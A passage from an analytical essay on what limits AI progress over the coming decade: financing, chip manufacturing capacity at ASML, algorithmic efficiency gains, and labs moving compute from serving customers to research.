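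Anthropic's easy borrowing and Microsoft's late deliveries both suggest that finance was not yet the constraint in 2026. But the hyperscalers were still paying for most of their construction themselves. As they come to depend more on lenders and shareholders, how quickly customers adopt AI will determine both what the laboratories earn and how much outsiders will lend.

### Ten years ahead

*Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises a March 2026 interview in which Patel argued that chip manufacturing is the long-run bottleneck. The scarcest part is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A chip maker upgrading a factory waits 12 to 18 months for new equipment, then needs time to install it and reach a good yield.

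This is probably right for the later 2020s, when money and power can increase more easily than the number of machines. It is less convincing over ten years. In that time a chip maker can build two factories in succession, and ASML can expand too if someone will pay for machines years before demand is certain. By then the tightest limit is more likely to be the share of economic output that the world will devote to compute. That share depends on whether AI has made the economy much larger, so customers would again be the limiting step.

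### Gains that need no construction

A better algorithm can run on existing chips, so a laboratory can use it within weeks. The research loop can therefore turn several times while a data centre is being built. The time needed for experiments and training runs limits the loop's speed, as does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.59-fold a year, as in the example of the three-year turn, while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling annually, progress would slow from 16 ECI points a year to 10. With a slope of 6.5 points per unit of log compute, the yearly gain from compute would drop from 9 points to 3, but algorithms would still add 7. That slope tends to overstate the total, so the proportions are more reliable than the point values.

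But algorithms might not keep improving at that pace. Epoch warns that labs with less compute than they hoped will run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. If the yearly logarithmic gain from algorithms also halved, progress would fall to between 6 and 7 points a year.

Laboratories can postpone this by moving chips from customers to researchers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two. Raising the researchers' share from half to three-quarters would give them 50% more compute without new chips, but it would halve the compute available to serve the customers who help pay for the chips. OpenAI could do this only once, because another 50% increase would take more compute than it has.
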